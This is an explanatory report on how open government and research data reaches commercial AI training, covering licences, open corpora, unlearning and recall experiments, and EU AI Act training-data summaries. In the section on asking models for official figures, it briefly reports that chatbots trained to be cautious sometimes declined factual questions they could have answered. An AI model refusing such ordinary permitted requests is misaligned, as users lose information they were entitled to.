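# Open government and research data in commercial AI training: uses, risks and governance

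## What is open data, and how does it reach an AI model?

Open data is data that anyone may access, use and share for any purpose, including commercial ones, subject to at most a few conditions, such as naming the source. Public bodies publish a great deal of it, including statistics, laws, maps, company filings and weather records. This is called open government data. Scientific work produces research data, such as protein structures, gene sequences and papers, but only some of it is open.

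An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so the companies that build models need very large amounts of data. Open data suits them well because it costs little or nothing and comes with permission to use it. Because developers do not need to ask, the publisher often never learns who took the data or what they built with it.

### Open, publicly available and controlled-access data

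Open Knowledge's *The Open Definition* says that "Open means anyone can freely access, use, modify, and share for any purpose". It allows only conditions that preserve provenance and openness, so a publisher can require credit, or require that altered copies stay open, but cannot exclude companies. The Open Data Handbook adds a technical test to this legal one: people must be able to get the data in bulk, in machine-readable form, for no more than the cost of reproducing it. A national statistics office that publishes its monthly unemployment table as a plain data file under an open licence passes both tests. The same table published under that licence only as a scanned image would fail the technical test.

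Publicly available data is a much larger category that includes anything a person can reach on the internet, whether or not the owner allows reuse. *Rethinking AI data*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that anyone can read a news site, but the publisher holds the copyright and can opt out of AI training under EU law. Legal texts add to the confusion over the word "public". In US law, a "public data asset" includes federal data that an agency could lawfully release but has not, and some of it will never be published.

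Controlled-access data is available only to approved users for approved purposes, often inside a secure computing environment that stops them from copying it out. Data from a health cohort, a group of people whose health researchers follow over many years, is usually controlled in this way. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, uses the term "shared data" for much the same thing. Its *Understanding our rights to access data* describes data that only certain people or groups can use, for purposes that a data sharing agreement might define. A company may well get access, but it has to apply.

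A developer already has permission to train on the unemployment table. To train on the news site, the developer needs either a deal with the publisher or a rule of copyright law that allows the copying. To train on the cohort data, the developer needs an approved application.

### How data becomes open

Some data is open because nobody holds copyright in it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, copyright does not cover works that federal officers or employees prepare as part of their official duties. A table that Census Bureau staff compile is therefore free for anyone in the country to copy. The rule does not cover all publicly funded research, because contractors and grantees can often hold copyright in what they produce with federal money, depending on the agency and the contract. It also does not stop the US government from claiming protection abroad. According to the legislative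 notes to the same section, most other governments hold copyright in their works, so reusing a British government table requires a licence.

Copyright also expires. On 1 January 2026, it lapsed in the United States for thousands of works from 1930 (Treisman, 2025, *The cultural works becoming public domain in 2026*). Expiry gives AI developers old books and newspapers to use, but it does very little to open up current statistics or gene sequences.

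For most other material, the owner has to grant a licence, which is a standing permission to everyone on stated terms. Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, writes the best-known set, and *About CC Licenses* explains what each one allows. British public bodies commonly use the *Open Government Licence for public sector information*, which the National Archives wrote and publishes.

| Licence | Commercial use | Main conditions | Open? |
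|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Yes | None; the creator gives up copyright | Yes |
| CC BY | Yes | Credit the creator | Yes |
| CC BY-SA ("share-alike") | Yes | Credit the creator; license adaptations on the same terms | Yes |
| UK Open Government Licence 3.0 | Yes | Acknowledge the source; link to the licence where possible | Yes |
| CC BY-NC | No | Credit the creator | No |
| CC BY-ND | Yes | Credit the creator; share only unaltered copies | No |

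The last two rows matter because people often assume that any Creative Commons label means a dataset is open. Anyone can download a CC BY-NC dataset for free, but the license prohibits commercial use.

A creator cannot revoke a Creative Commons licence, so anyone who has received the material, including an AI developer, may keep using it under the original terms, even if the creator stops distributing it or changes the terms of future releases. The British licence is also perpetual, but a user who breaks its conditions automatically loses the rights it grants. It does not cover personal data or rights held by third parties, and it does not guarantee that the information is correct or that the supply will continue. It is legally disputed whether any of these conditions still apply once a company has trained a model on the data.

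### Why governments and research funders adopted it

The main American statute is the OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019 as part of a wider act on evidence-based policymaking. Federal agencies must by default keep their data in open formats, put releasable data under an open licence, and list what they hold in a central catalogue, Data.gov. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, did not issue detailed instructions until six years later. Its memorandum, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), gives transparency, accountability, civic participation, and innovation by companies and universities as reasons for openness. The opening paragraph also names innovation in artificial intelligence. The memorandum dates from the last days of the Biden administration and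 remains in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*.

The European Union's equivalent is the Open Data Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/1024* (2019), which replaced rules dating from 2003. Member states must make the documents it covers reusable for commercial and non-commercial purposes, normally charging no more than the marginal cost of supplying them. The preamble mentions transparency and the more practical benefit that people who reuse the data report its faults, which the public body can then correct.

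The case for opening research data is different. The directive requires member states to adopt open-access policies for publicly funded research data, on the grounds that openness reduces needless duplication, speeds up discovery and helps to combat fraud. The fraud argument rests on reproducibility, the principle that other scientists should be able to check a result against the evidence for it. The directive's definition of research data therefore covers the evidence researchers need to validate a finding, but not the articles that report it.

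Commercial reuse was an aim of these laws. The 2019 European text mentions artificial intelligence several times, but its drafters almost certainly did not have general-purpose chatbots in mind. Terms of access now differ between countries and are changing.

### What developers use data for

Developers use data in four main ways, and what they need from a dataset depends on which one they have in mind.

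Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model starts as a vast set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Through many repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of reasoning. It does not store a copy of the dataset, though it may reproduce some passages word for word and retain nothing recognisable of others. An unemployment table contributes a few thousand tokens, and the model may not retain any of its figures.

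Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit it to a task. A developer might use official questions and answers about welfare benefits to make a model better at advising claimants. According to *A Fourth Wave of Open Data?* (Chafetz, Saxena and Verhulst, 2024), pretraining needs a large volume of diverse data with documentation that makes the sources clear, while fine-tuning needs accurate, relevant and balanced data with clear labels and a record of how people collected and annotated it.

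Retrieval supplies data to a model without changing the model itself. When a user asks a question, the surrounding software searches a collection of documents or queries a database, then adds the results to the model's input along with the question. The answer can then name its source and use data newer than the model's training data, such as this month's unemployment rate.

In evaluation, the developer tests a model by asking it questions with known answers, such as what the unemployment rate was in a given month, and counting how often it gets them right. The score fairly measures what the model can work out only if the answers were not in its training data. This is hard to ensure with open data, since anyone can copy the answers onto another website.

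### Four routes to the developer

Suppose Britain's statistics office publishes its unemployment table under the Open Government Licence. The web page shows the latest figures and offers the full series as a file. A separate note explains how the survey defines unemployment and which figures are provisional, and a line at the foot of the page states the licence. The table can reach a developer by web crawl, by bulk download, in a corpus that a third party has compiled, or through a live interface. Along the way, it can become separated from its licence and documentation, and the office may no longer know who is using it.

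A web crawler is a program that saves a page, follows its links and saves those pages too. *Rethinking AI data* reports that Common Crawl, a public archive made this way, held over 300 billion pages in early 2026. Crawls of this kind include government websites along with news, blogs and social media. A developer downloads part of the archive, extracts the text from the web code, and filters out duplicates and apparent junk. The licence is easily lost during extraction, because software has difficulty distinguishing a line in a page footer from a menu or a cookie notice. The methods note may survive as a separate page, but it is no longer linked to the figures. If the crawler skips data files, the full series never enters the archive. The office's server logs may record the crawler's visit, but not who later downloaded the page from the archive.

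Experiments at the Open Data Institute are consistent with crawls picking up government prose and missing most government tables. *Governments as data providers for AI*, the Open Source Initiative's summary of a talk by institute researcher Neil Majithia, describes them. The institute compared ordinary language models with versions that had "forgotten" the content of UK government websites. The altered versions gave more false answers, so the pages had evidently been in the training data and improved the models' accuracy. When the researchers prompted models for figures from data.gov.uk, the national portal for structured datasets, they mostly failed to get them. This is weak evidence that the datasets were absent from the training data, since a model can train on a table and retain none of its numbers.

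In a bulk download, the developer takes the whole file from the portal, and nothing need be lost at that stage. In the United States, an agency's public inventory must give the names and definitions of the variables in each dataset, the date of the last update and, where practicable, any restriction on use. This information is lost later, when an engineer at the company turns the table into text and mixes it with other data, unless somebody has built a system to keep the licence and notes with the data. The publisher may record only that a download took place. This is by design, since the OMB guidance sets the goal that any person can get open data at any time "without providing personal identification".

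AI developers often get official statistics from a third party instead of the statistics office. A researcher or company gathers tables from dozens of portals, cleans them, and uploads the result under a new name to Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing datasets and models. The office sees the compiler's download but none of the later copies, and each copy is another chance for the notice to be dropped. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application. In the chains where all three were labelled with a permissive software licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause), 96.5% of the datasets lacked the licence text that those licences require every copy to include. Even when a dataset included its full licence text and copyright notice, only 27.59% of the models trained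 on it kept the notice. An earlier audit by the same research group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a model in the same licence category.

These percentages do not transfer directly to government data, which neither audit examined separately. The Open Government Licence requires an acknowledgement and, where possible, a link, so a missing licence file would not breach it. The share-alike figure measures changed labels, and a changed label is a breach only if the model counts as an adaptation of the data. But government data can lose its notices in the same way, because a notice survives only if each person who copies the data also copies the notice. Outsiders cannot make these counts for proprietary models because, according to the 2025 audit, their makers typically do not disclose the training data.

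A live interface, or API, lets a program request a particular figure from the publisher's server and receive it immediately. The European Union requires public bodies to offer frequently updated data this way as soon as they collect it, where they have the means. APIs are best suited to retrieval, where a chatbot fetches data such as the newest unemployment rate while the user waits. The publisher can include the source, the licence and a warning that the figure is provisional in the reply, but whether the user sees them depends on how the developer built the chatbot. A developer can also call the API repeatedly and train on the stored replies, which has the same effect as a bulk download but takes longer.

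The publisher can learn more on this route than on any other, since each request reaches its own server and it could issue a key to every user. Even then, it would see only the developer's machine, not the person who asked the question, and it could not tell whether a request was for a lookup or for training data. In the United States, OMB guidance allows agencies to limit the rate of requests to fend off attacks, but not to hold back harmless scraping or archiving. An agency that wanted to know which AI companies use its data would have to make them register, and the guidance lists registration requirements among the impediments to open data.

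## Which open text goes into language models?

AI companies rarely publish a full list of what they train on, but some groups that compile open text for training publish full lists of what their collections contain. Three of these collections are large and well documented. Pleias, a French AI company, maintains Common Corpus. Researchers at the University of Toronto, Hugging Face, the non-profit EleutherAI and other organisations built the Common Pile. The ALEA Institute, a non-profit concerned with legal and ethical AI, built KL3M. Anyone can download these collections, including commercial developers, so their contents show which kinds of open text exist in bulk and how much of each.

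### What Common Corpus contains

Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, count 517 million documents and about 2.0 trillion tokens, almost half of them English.

| Collection | Contents | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Public-domain books and newspapers | 886 | 44% |
| Open Government | Legal, financial and administrative documents | 407 | 20% |
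| Open Code | Openly licensed software | 283 | 14% |
| Open Science | Papers, theses and other research documents | 281 | 14% |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts | 73 | 4% |
| Open Semantic | Facts from the database Wikidata, written out as text | 68 | 3% |
| Total | | 1,999 | |

Finance Commons, the much smaller of Open Government's two parts, holds about 23 billion tokens. Most of them come from the annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and from documents of the French market regulator, the AMF. World Trade Organization papers and EU procurement notices make up most of the rest. Finance Commons also includes 1.36 million of the original PDFs, which developers can use to train models to read page layouts as well as words.

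Legal Commons is many times larger, and over half of it comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose 201 billion tokens make up about half of everything in Open Government. These are office actions from 2019 to 2022, the letters in which examiners accept or object to applications. EU legislation and other documents from the EU's publications office add 97 billion tokens, American court opinions 36 billion, and documents from French administrative bodies 25 billion.

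Common Corpus has 3.6 billion tokens in Maltese, a language with roughly half a million speakers. That is more than it has in Japanese, Arabic or Chinese, probably because the EU publishes its laws in Maltese.

Open Culture is mostly old newspapers and books from national libraries. Its three largest parts are 199 billion tokens of American newspapers that the Library of Congress digitised, 174 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from other sources, and 111 billion tokens of French newspapers. Much of this text dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It can teach a model history and a range of prose styles, but not current law or science, and some of it expresses the prejudices of its time. Pleias uses a classifier it trained to find such passages, then removes them or has a model rewrite them.

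### The same kinds of text in other corpora

The Common Pile and KL3M draw on many of the same publishers, but in very different proportions. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of its sources in gigabytes, and about four gigabytes make a billion tokens. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) extrapolates token counts from a sample of about 60% of the documents. The table gives every size in billions of tokens, using the Common Pile's figures after filtering.

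| Type of text | Common Corpus | Common Pile | KL3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulations and EU official documents | 97 | 1 | 79 |
| Court opinions and case records | 36 | 19 | 95 |
| Patents and patent-office letters | 201 | 165 | 82 |
| Parliamentary debates | Included, size not listed | 2 | Hearings, counted under "other" |
| Company filings | 19 | None | 975 |
| Other official documents | 38 | 9 | 117 |
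| Scientific papers | 281 | 88 | None |
| Public-domain books and newspapers | 886 | 34 | None |

The columns cannot be added to give a total for open text, because the corpora overlap. For example, all three include the Caselaw Access Project, which digitised Harvard Law School's collection of American court decisions. Each group also splits text into tokens differently, so small differences between columns mean little.

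The corpora differ most in which company filings they include. The only SEC filings in Common Corpus are annual reports. KL3M includes filings of every kind and the documents embedded in them, which make up 74 million documents and 72% of the corpus. Patents are the largest source in the Common Pile, at 661 gigabytes. Its other government sources are court decisions (77 gigabytes), documents from the US Government Publishing Office (36), the debates of the British parliaments and assemblies (10) and federal rule-making documents (5).

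Its scientific text comes from three collections. The largest, peS2o, supplies 183 gigabytes from 6.1 million openly licensed papers, most often in medicine and biology. PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, supplies 147 gigabytes. arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, supplies about 22 gigabytes.

Most papers on arXiv are free to read but not openly licensed. Kandpal and colleagues could take the abstracts of all 2.5 million papers, because arXiv releases those under CC0. Only 321,000 papers, about 13%, had a licence that let the team include the full text.

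Compilers also disagree about what counts as open. About two-thirds of the Open Science section of Common Corpus comes through OpenAlex, a catalogue that records the licence of each paper. Kandpal and colleagues chose not to use OpenAlex because they consider its licence records unreliable. Bommarito and colleagues claim that even a brief look at Common Corpus turns up a significant amount of copyrighted material. They give no count, examined an earlier version, and publish a competing corpus, so the size of the problem is unknown. The 281 billion tokens of Open Science are best read as an upper estimate of the open text it contains.

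Official statistics are almost absent from these lists. No national statistics office is listed as a source for any of the three corpora, though some statistical publications are included with other government documents. Pleias also removed spreadsheet-style data files, and files that were at least three-quarters digits, from its code collection. Britain's unemployment table would fit poorly in any of these corpora unless someone first turned it into prose. Pleias has done this for Wikidata, with help from the German branch of Wikimedia, turning coded entries into lines such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary".

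### Small shares and specialised subjects

Langlais and colleagues report that well-documented 2025 models, including DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. All 407 billion tokens of Open Government, used once, would make up 2.9% of the smaller figure and 1.1% of the larger. Adding Open Science would raise the shares to 4.9% and 1.9%. The whole of Common Corpus is enough to train a modest model by itself, but it would cover only about a seventh of the smallest of these training sets.

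Actual shares could be higher or lower, because developers do not use every source equally. The Common Pile is a rare documented example, because Kandpal and colleagues published how heavily they weighted each source. They trained a separate small model on each of the larger sources and tested it on general knowledge and common sense. They then repeated the sources that did well up to six times and used only a quarter of some that did badly. Patents were in the second group because their wording is repetitive and unlike ordinary English. Government text therefore shrank from 43% of the filtered corpus to under 9% of the final model's training data. Scientific papers grew from 19% to 34%, mostly because the team repeated peS2o six times.

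A share of 1% or 2% can still matter a good deal for a specialised subject. A model learns patent law mainly from text about patents, and the rest of its training data may contain little of that. Bommarito and colleagues argue that government documents are valuable for their technical vocabulary and step-by-step procedures, and that experts have usually reviewed them. Their corpus includes advice on cooking a turducken safely, as well as a 1951 handbook for loggers and federal protocols for testing vitamins, two sources that a general web crawl seems unlikely to replace.

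The experimental evidence is suggestive but limited. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on seven corpora and compared their scores. The model trained on their own data matched or narrowly beat the one trained on FineWeb, a popular set of filtered web pages, on two tests of school and academic knowledge. Its lead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing earns about 25, was only 29.5 to 29.1. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 39.9 and the FineWeb model scored 48.2.

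The result was clearer for a larger model with 7 billion parameters, which beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests and did best on knowledge and programming. The models it was compared with dated from 2023. Government text was a minor part of its training data, so the result is better evidence for open text in general than for government text. Training on KL3M, which is mostly company filings plus legal and government documents, gave the lowest average score of the seven corpora. Filings and official documents seem to be poor training data when used alone.

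None of these tests focuses on law or finance, where the benefit should be greatest. In a more relevant experiment by the Open Data Institute, models that had "forgotten" British government pages gave more false answers.

The value of open text is easier to show for smaller languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center used the French books and newspapers in Common Corpus as the main French source for its Salamandra models. Dutch developers had even less text to work with until van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, gathered 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained, which would be about a quarter of one percent of a 14-trillion-token training set.

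### The open data paradox

Much of the text that anyone may reuse is hard to find on the web, and even harder to find in the web data that developers train on. Langlais and colleagues call this the open data paradox. They compared their material with the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb and found an overlap of under 2% of pages, which is low for material that its publishers want people to reuse. The full overlap may differ, because the comparison leaves out smaller sites and some documents also circulate as copies on other sites.

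Web text usually reaches language models through Common Crawl. Developers have filtered many training sets from it, including FineWeb, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes using a filtered version as the general practice.

Format keeps a lot of open material out of these training sets. Scientific papers and regulatory filings are often PDFs, which a pipeline built for web pages may discard. Libraries tend to offer their collections as bulk downloads or through an API, which a crawler that follows links will miss. Pleias had to collect these sources one at a time.

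Old documents also contain errors made by the software that converts scanned pages into text. In one French newspaper from January 1793, the national library estimated that 85% of the words were valid, while Pleias's tool gave the text a quality score of 59%. Kandpal and colleagues mainly discarded bad scans, and their filters cut one natural history library from 42 million items to 15 million. Pleias repairs them with a language model. Its researchers acknowledge that on badly damaged pages the model rewrites the text instead of correcting it, so some passages in Common Corpus may never have appeared in print.

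Finding open material in Common Crawl also takes a lot of work. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 of its snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons marker. Many markers applied only to a photograph on the page, so the team checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept 537. After removing duplicates and low-quality text, they were left with 58 gigabytes from roughly a decade of crawling.

The paradox may be weakening as developers get better at reading PDFs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists FinePDFs, a large collection of text extracted from PDFs, among the model's training sources. The under-2% figure comes from a comparison with web pages and does not cover collections like FinePDFs.

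### From The Pile to the present

EleutherAI set the pattern for these corpora with The Pile, which it released at the end of 2020. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. Several came from governments or publicly funded science: PubMed Central, summaries of federal health research grants, the background sections of US patents, American court opinions and the debates of the European Parliament. The Pile also included Books3, a collection of books copied from a private file-sharing site. Complaints about copyrighted material eventually led to The Pile's removal from its download site.

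Its successors kept the public sources and dropped the pirated books. Common Corpus first appeared in 2024 and had reached 2.0 trillion tokens by that November, including 388 billion from government documents, according to *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (Willison, 2024). KL3M and the Common Pile followed in 2025. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller corpus from the same year, with 211 billion tokens drawn from company filings, patents, papers, government websites and a good deal of machine-written text. That corpus includes some government pages with no explicit licence, on the argument that fair use under US copyright law would protect the copying. By the definition used here, those pages are publicly available but not necessarily open.

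New corpora increasingly build on older ones. The English, German, Danish and code portions of the Dutch corpus come from existing collections, including Common Corpus. Other corpora concentrate on a single archive. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, presents 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, with a record of the rights in each document.

### Which companies have used them

The best-documented commercial uses are also the oldest. Biderman and colleagues list Jurassic-1, to which the Israeli company AI21 Labs sold access, among the models trained on The Pile. They also report that Anthropic used the dataset's court opinions, patent backgrounds and arXiv papers in research models in 2021, and that NVIDIA and Microsoft trained a joint model the same year on its arXiv papers, biomedical abstracts and grant summaries.

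Common Corpus has less documented use than its publicity suggests. Pleias trained its own models only on the corpus, and NVIDIA used the repaired scans to build a model that corrects errors in text. Langlais and colleagues also name Anthropic as a user, but they cite an experiment that examined a model's inner workings, which is not evidence that Anthropic trained its Claude models on the corpus. Most of the other users they name are European research projects.

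By contrast, most of the training text for the German-English model of 2026 builds on collections that a company, NVIDIA, has released. The model's developers say outsiders could reconstruct about 99% of the mixture from public sources. Much of that is web text that people can download but that its authors have not necessarily licensed.

More companies may use open text than the short list of known users shows. EleutherAI argues in *The Common Pile v0.1*, its blog post announcing the corpus, that copyright lawsuits have barely changed how developers gather data but have made them much less willing to describe it. A company can also download PubMed Central or the patent archive directly from the US government, in which case none of these corpora would appear in its records.

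## How can an outsider tell what a commercial model was trained on?

Outsiders can test a model's knowledge or read what its developer has published about the training data. Both kinds of evidence indicate that government text goes into commercial models. However, they rarely show which datasets a company used, or how much of each, unless the company has chosen to list them.

### Making a model forget government pages

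The cleanest way to measure what a source contributes would be to train the same model twice, with and without the source, but outsiders have neither the training data nor the money. The Open Data Institute experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (Majithia and Simperl, 2024), used a cheaper substitute called unlearning. It trained finished models in reverse on pages from government websites to make the models "forget" those pages.

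Unlearning acts on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.7 on that token, and one that gave it 5% has a loss of 3.0. Ordinary training lowers the average loss. Unlearning raises it on the target pages, G, while holding it steady on some other "safe" text, S. If L is the loss and θₜ is the model after t steps, each step aims for:

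L(θₜ₊₁, G) > L(θₜ, G)

L(θₜ₊₁, S) ≈ L(θₜ, S)

Raising the loss on G alone could soon ruin the model's English, because the pages are in English. The procedure therefore also penalises the model whenever its predictions on S drift from the original model's.

The target was a set of about 20 UK government web pages on welfare. More than half covered Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and most of the others covered Child Benefit and support for disabled children. All of them were in Common Crawl before April 2024, so developers could have trained on them. The safe text came from a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law.

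Majithia and Simperl ran 1,000 steps of unlearning on five small models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), two of Google's Gemma (2 billion) and one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (3 billion). Anyone can download these models and change their parameters, as unlearning requires. Before and after unlearning, they asked each model 18 questions that the pages covered, such as who can claim Universal Credit if they have children, and a control question about welfare in the United States. Majithia read all 190 answers and counted the wrong, missing and invented facts in each.

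These knowledge errors rose by 42.6% on average. The models wrote about as fluently as before, and their answers to the control question did not get worse. Unlearning had little effect on answers about mental health support for veterans, but it made answers much less accurate on receiving Child Benefit abroad and on how the benefit interacts with Universal Credit. To find out why, the researchers searched Google for each question and counted how many of the first ten non-government results could answer it. Unlearning did the most harm where that number was low. The researchers conclude that official pages contribute most to a model's answers on subjects that few other sites cover.

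The experiment shows that the models contained information found on the pages and that unlearning removed some of it, but it cannot show where that information came from. Raising the loss on a sentence about Child Benefit makes the model less likely to produce the fact in that sentence, whether the fact came from a government page, a charity's advice site or a newspaper. The Google counts do not resolve this, because a fact that many sites repeat is probably also harder to erase.

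The control question was also too remote to rule out wider damage. A question about a British benefit outside the 20 pages, such as the State Pension, would have shown whether the procedure had harmed the models' knowledge of British welfare in general. The 42.6% figure is rough because the test used one reader and 18 questions. The models very probably trained on these pages, since Common Crawl held them all, and the pages probably helped, but how much they helped is uncertain.

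### Asking a model for official figures

The institute's other experiment tested whether models could recall figures from data.gov.uk. Majithia and Simperl took five datasets from a random sample of the portal's files: household smoke alarms, police stop and search, injuries to rail workers, deaths from air pollution in London, and farm costs. They again used two versions each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

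The base versions, which continue whatever text they receive, got 12 prompts per figure. These combined four wordings, one of which imitated a row in a data file, with zero, one or five examples from earlier years. The versions tuned for conversation got one direct question per figure. In total, 5 of the 195 attempts succeeded.

The researchers conclude that data.gov.uk "is not a data provider for AI", which is more than the test can support. They also asked the models for two figures that newspapers often report, the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK population. Only Llama, the largest of the three models, got any of these right. Both figures were almost certainly in the training data for Gemma and Qwen, so those models' wrong answers about smoke alarms are poor evidence that the smoke alarm data was missing.

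A correct answer about a figure in a table is much stronger evidence that a model trained on the table than a wrong answer is that it didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on the table recalls the figure 10% of the time, and a model not trained on it guesses the figure 2% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the table was in the training data by five (10/2), while a wrong answer barely lowers them, multiplying them by about 0.92 (90/98). Rewording the question and asking again adds little, because a model that did not retain the figure will miss it however the question is worded.

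A correct answer does not prove that a model was trained on the original file, because the model could have picked up the number elsewhere. The stop-and-search rate is also a headline figure on another government website, and the estimate of pollution deaths has circulated well beyond the portal.

Long passages in a model's output are better evidence of its training data than numbers, because a model would not produce several paragraphs of a news article by chance. In its lawsuit against Microsoft, the New York Times presented examples in which GPT-4 received the opening of an article and continued it almost word for word. The same test works less well for public documents. A statute or court opinion exists in so many copies that even an exact reproduction would not show whether the developer took it from the official site, a web crawl or a commercial database, and most statistical tables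 contain no distinctive passages.

These early results come from small models and may not hold for the much larger ones that companies now sell. Larger models tend to retain more of their training data, as Llama's better results on the control figures suggest, so repeating the recall test on them might find more government statistics. The results would also be harder to interpret, because many chatbots can search the web and a correct figure may come from a web search rather than training. Developers also train chatbots to be cautious, so some decline questions they could have answered, as happened a few times in this study.

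Outsiders cannot use unlearning when the company keeps the model's parameters private. They also cannot use influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. This method requires access to the parameters and the documents in question, as well as a great deal of computing power. For the leading closed models, an outsider can only ask questions and study the replies.

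### What EU law requires developers to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The duty began on 2 August 2025 and also covers models that anyone can download for free. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began.

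The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers must fill in a standard form published by the European Commission. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and the reasoning behind it, and sets a different level of detail for each kind of source.

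| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the developer used any, and whether it was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own crawling | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
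| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |

Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 of them, whichever is fewer. Developers report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens".

A company could comply fully with these rules without naming most of its open government data. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used to train the model. For a developer that used 15 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 450 billion tokens. All the government text in Common Corpus, 407 billion tokens, would fall below that threshold if the developer had obtained it as a separate dataset.

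The list of domains would not supply the missing information, because it covers only what the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. Government pages obtained through Common Crawl count as part of a public dataset, so their addresses do not appear. Developers also have to give only the top two levels of each address. If this rule is read literally, ons.gov.uk, the site of Britain's statistics office, would be listed as gov.uk, the ending it shares with other British government sites.

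No one checks the companies' summaries against the training data. The AI Office can verify that a company has filled in the form properly, but it will not investigate whether particular content went into the model. Kieran Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares some of the first summaries and points out that companies report whether they used a type of source, but not how much of it. The size bands are also so broad that Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, falls in the same text band as the largest commercial models.

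In the same notice, the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they crawled a particular domain and trained on its content. This measure is voluntary, but it might help a statistics office more than the summary does.

### The Dublin audit

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades these summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) divide the form into 242 items. An evaluator scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1, weights the scores by importance, and averages them into two letter grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether readers can find, understand and act on the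 document. Another evaluator then checks the scores.

A developer can get a high grade by completing the form well without opening its training data. The auditors cannot see the data either, so they cannot detect a plausible false answer. They also skip sections that do not apply, which helps developers with simple data. Bria AI, which says it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, gets A+ for usefulness although the form requires very little information about such data. A low grade does not prove that a company has broken the law, because the auditors count optional fields as compulsory.

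In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to assess, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. That was still the case in March, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). The large companies began publishing many summaries as the enforcement date approached. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, of which the auditors had graded 64. They judged that another 46 models needed a summary but had none.

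The count of missing summaries is preliminary and depends partly on how one treats model families. For example, the lab lists "Gemini Flash 3.1 Lite" as missing a summary, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a member. The Commission lets several models share a summary if its content would be identical for each of them. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a large family meets that condition.

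The grades show a wide gap between developers that publish their data or methods and those that lead the market.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
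| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

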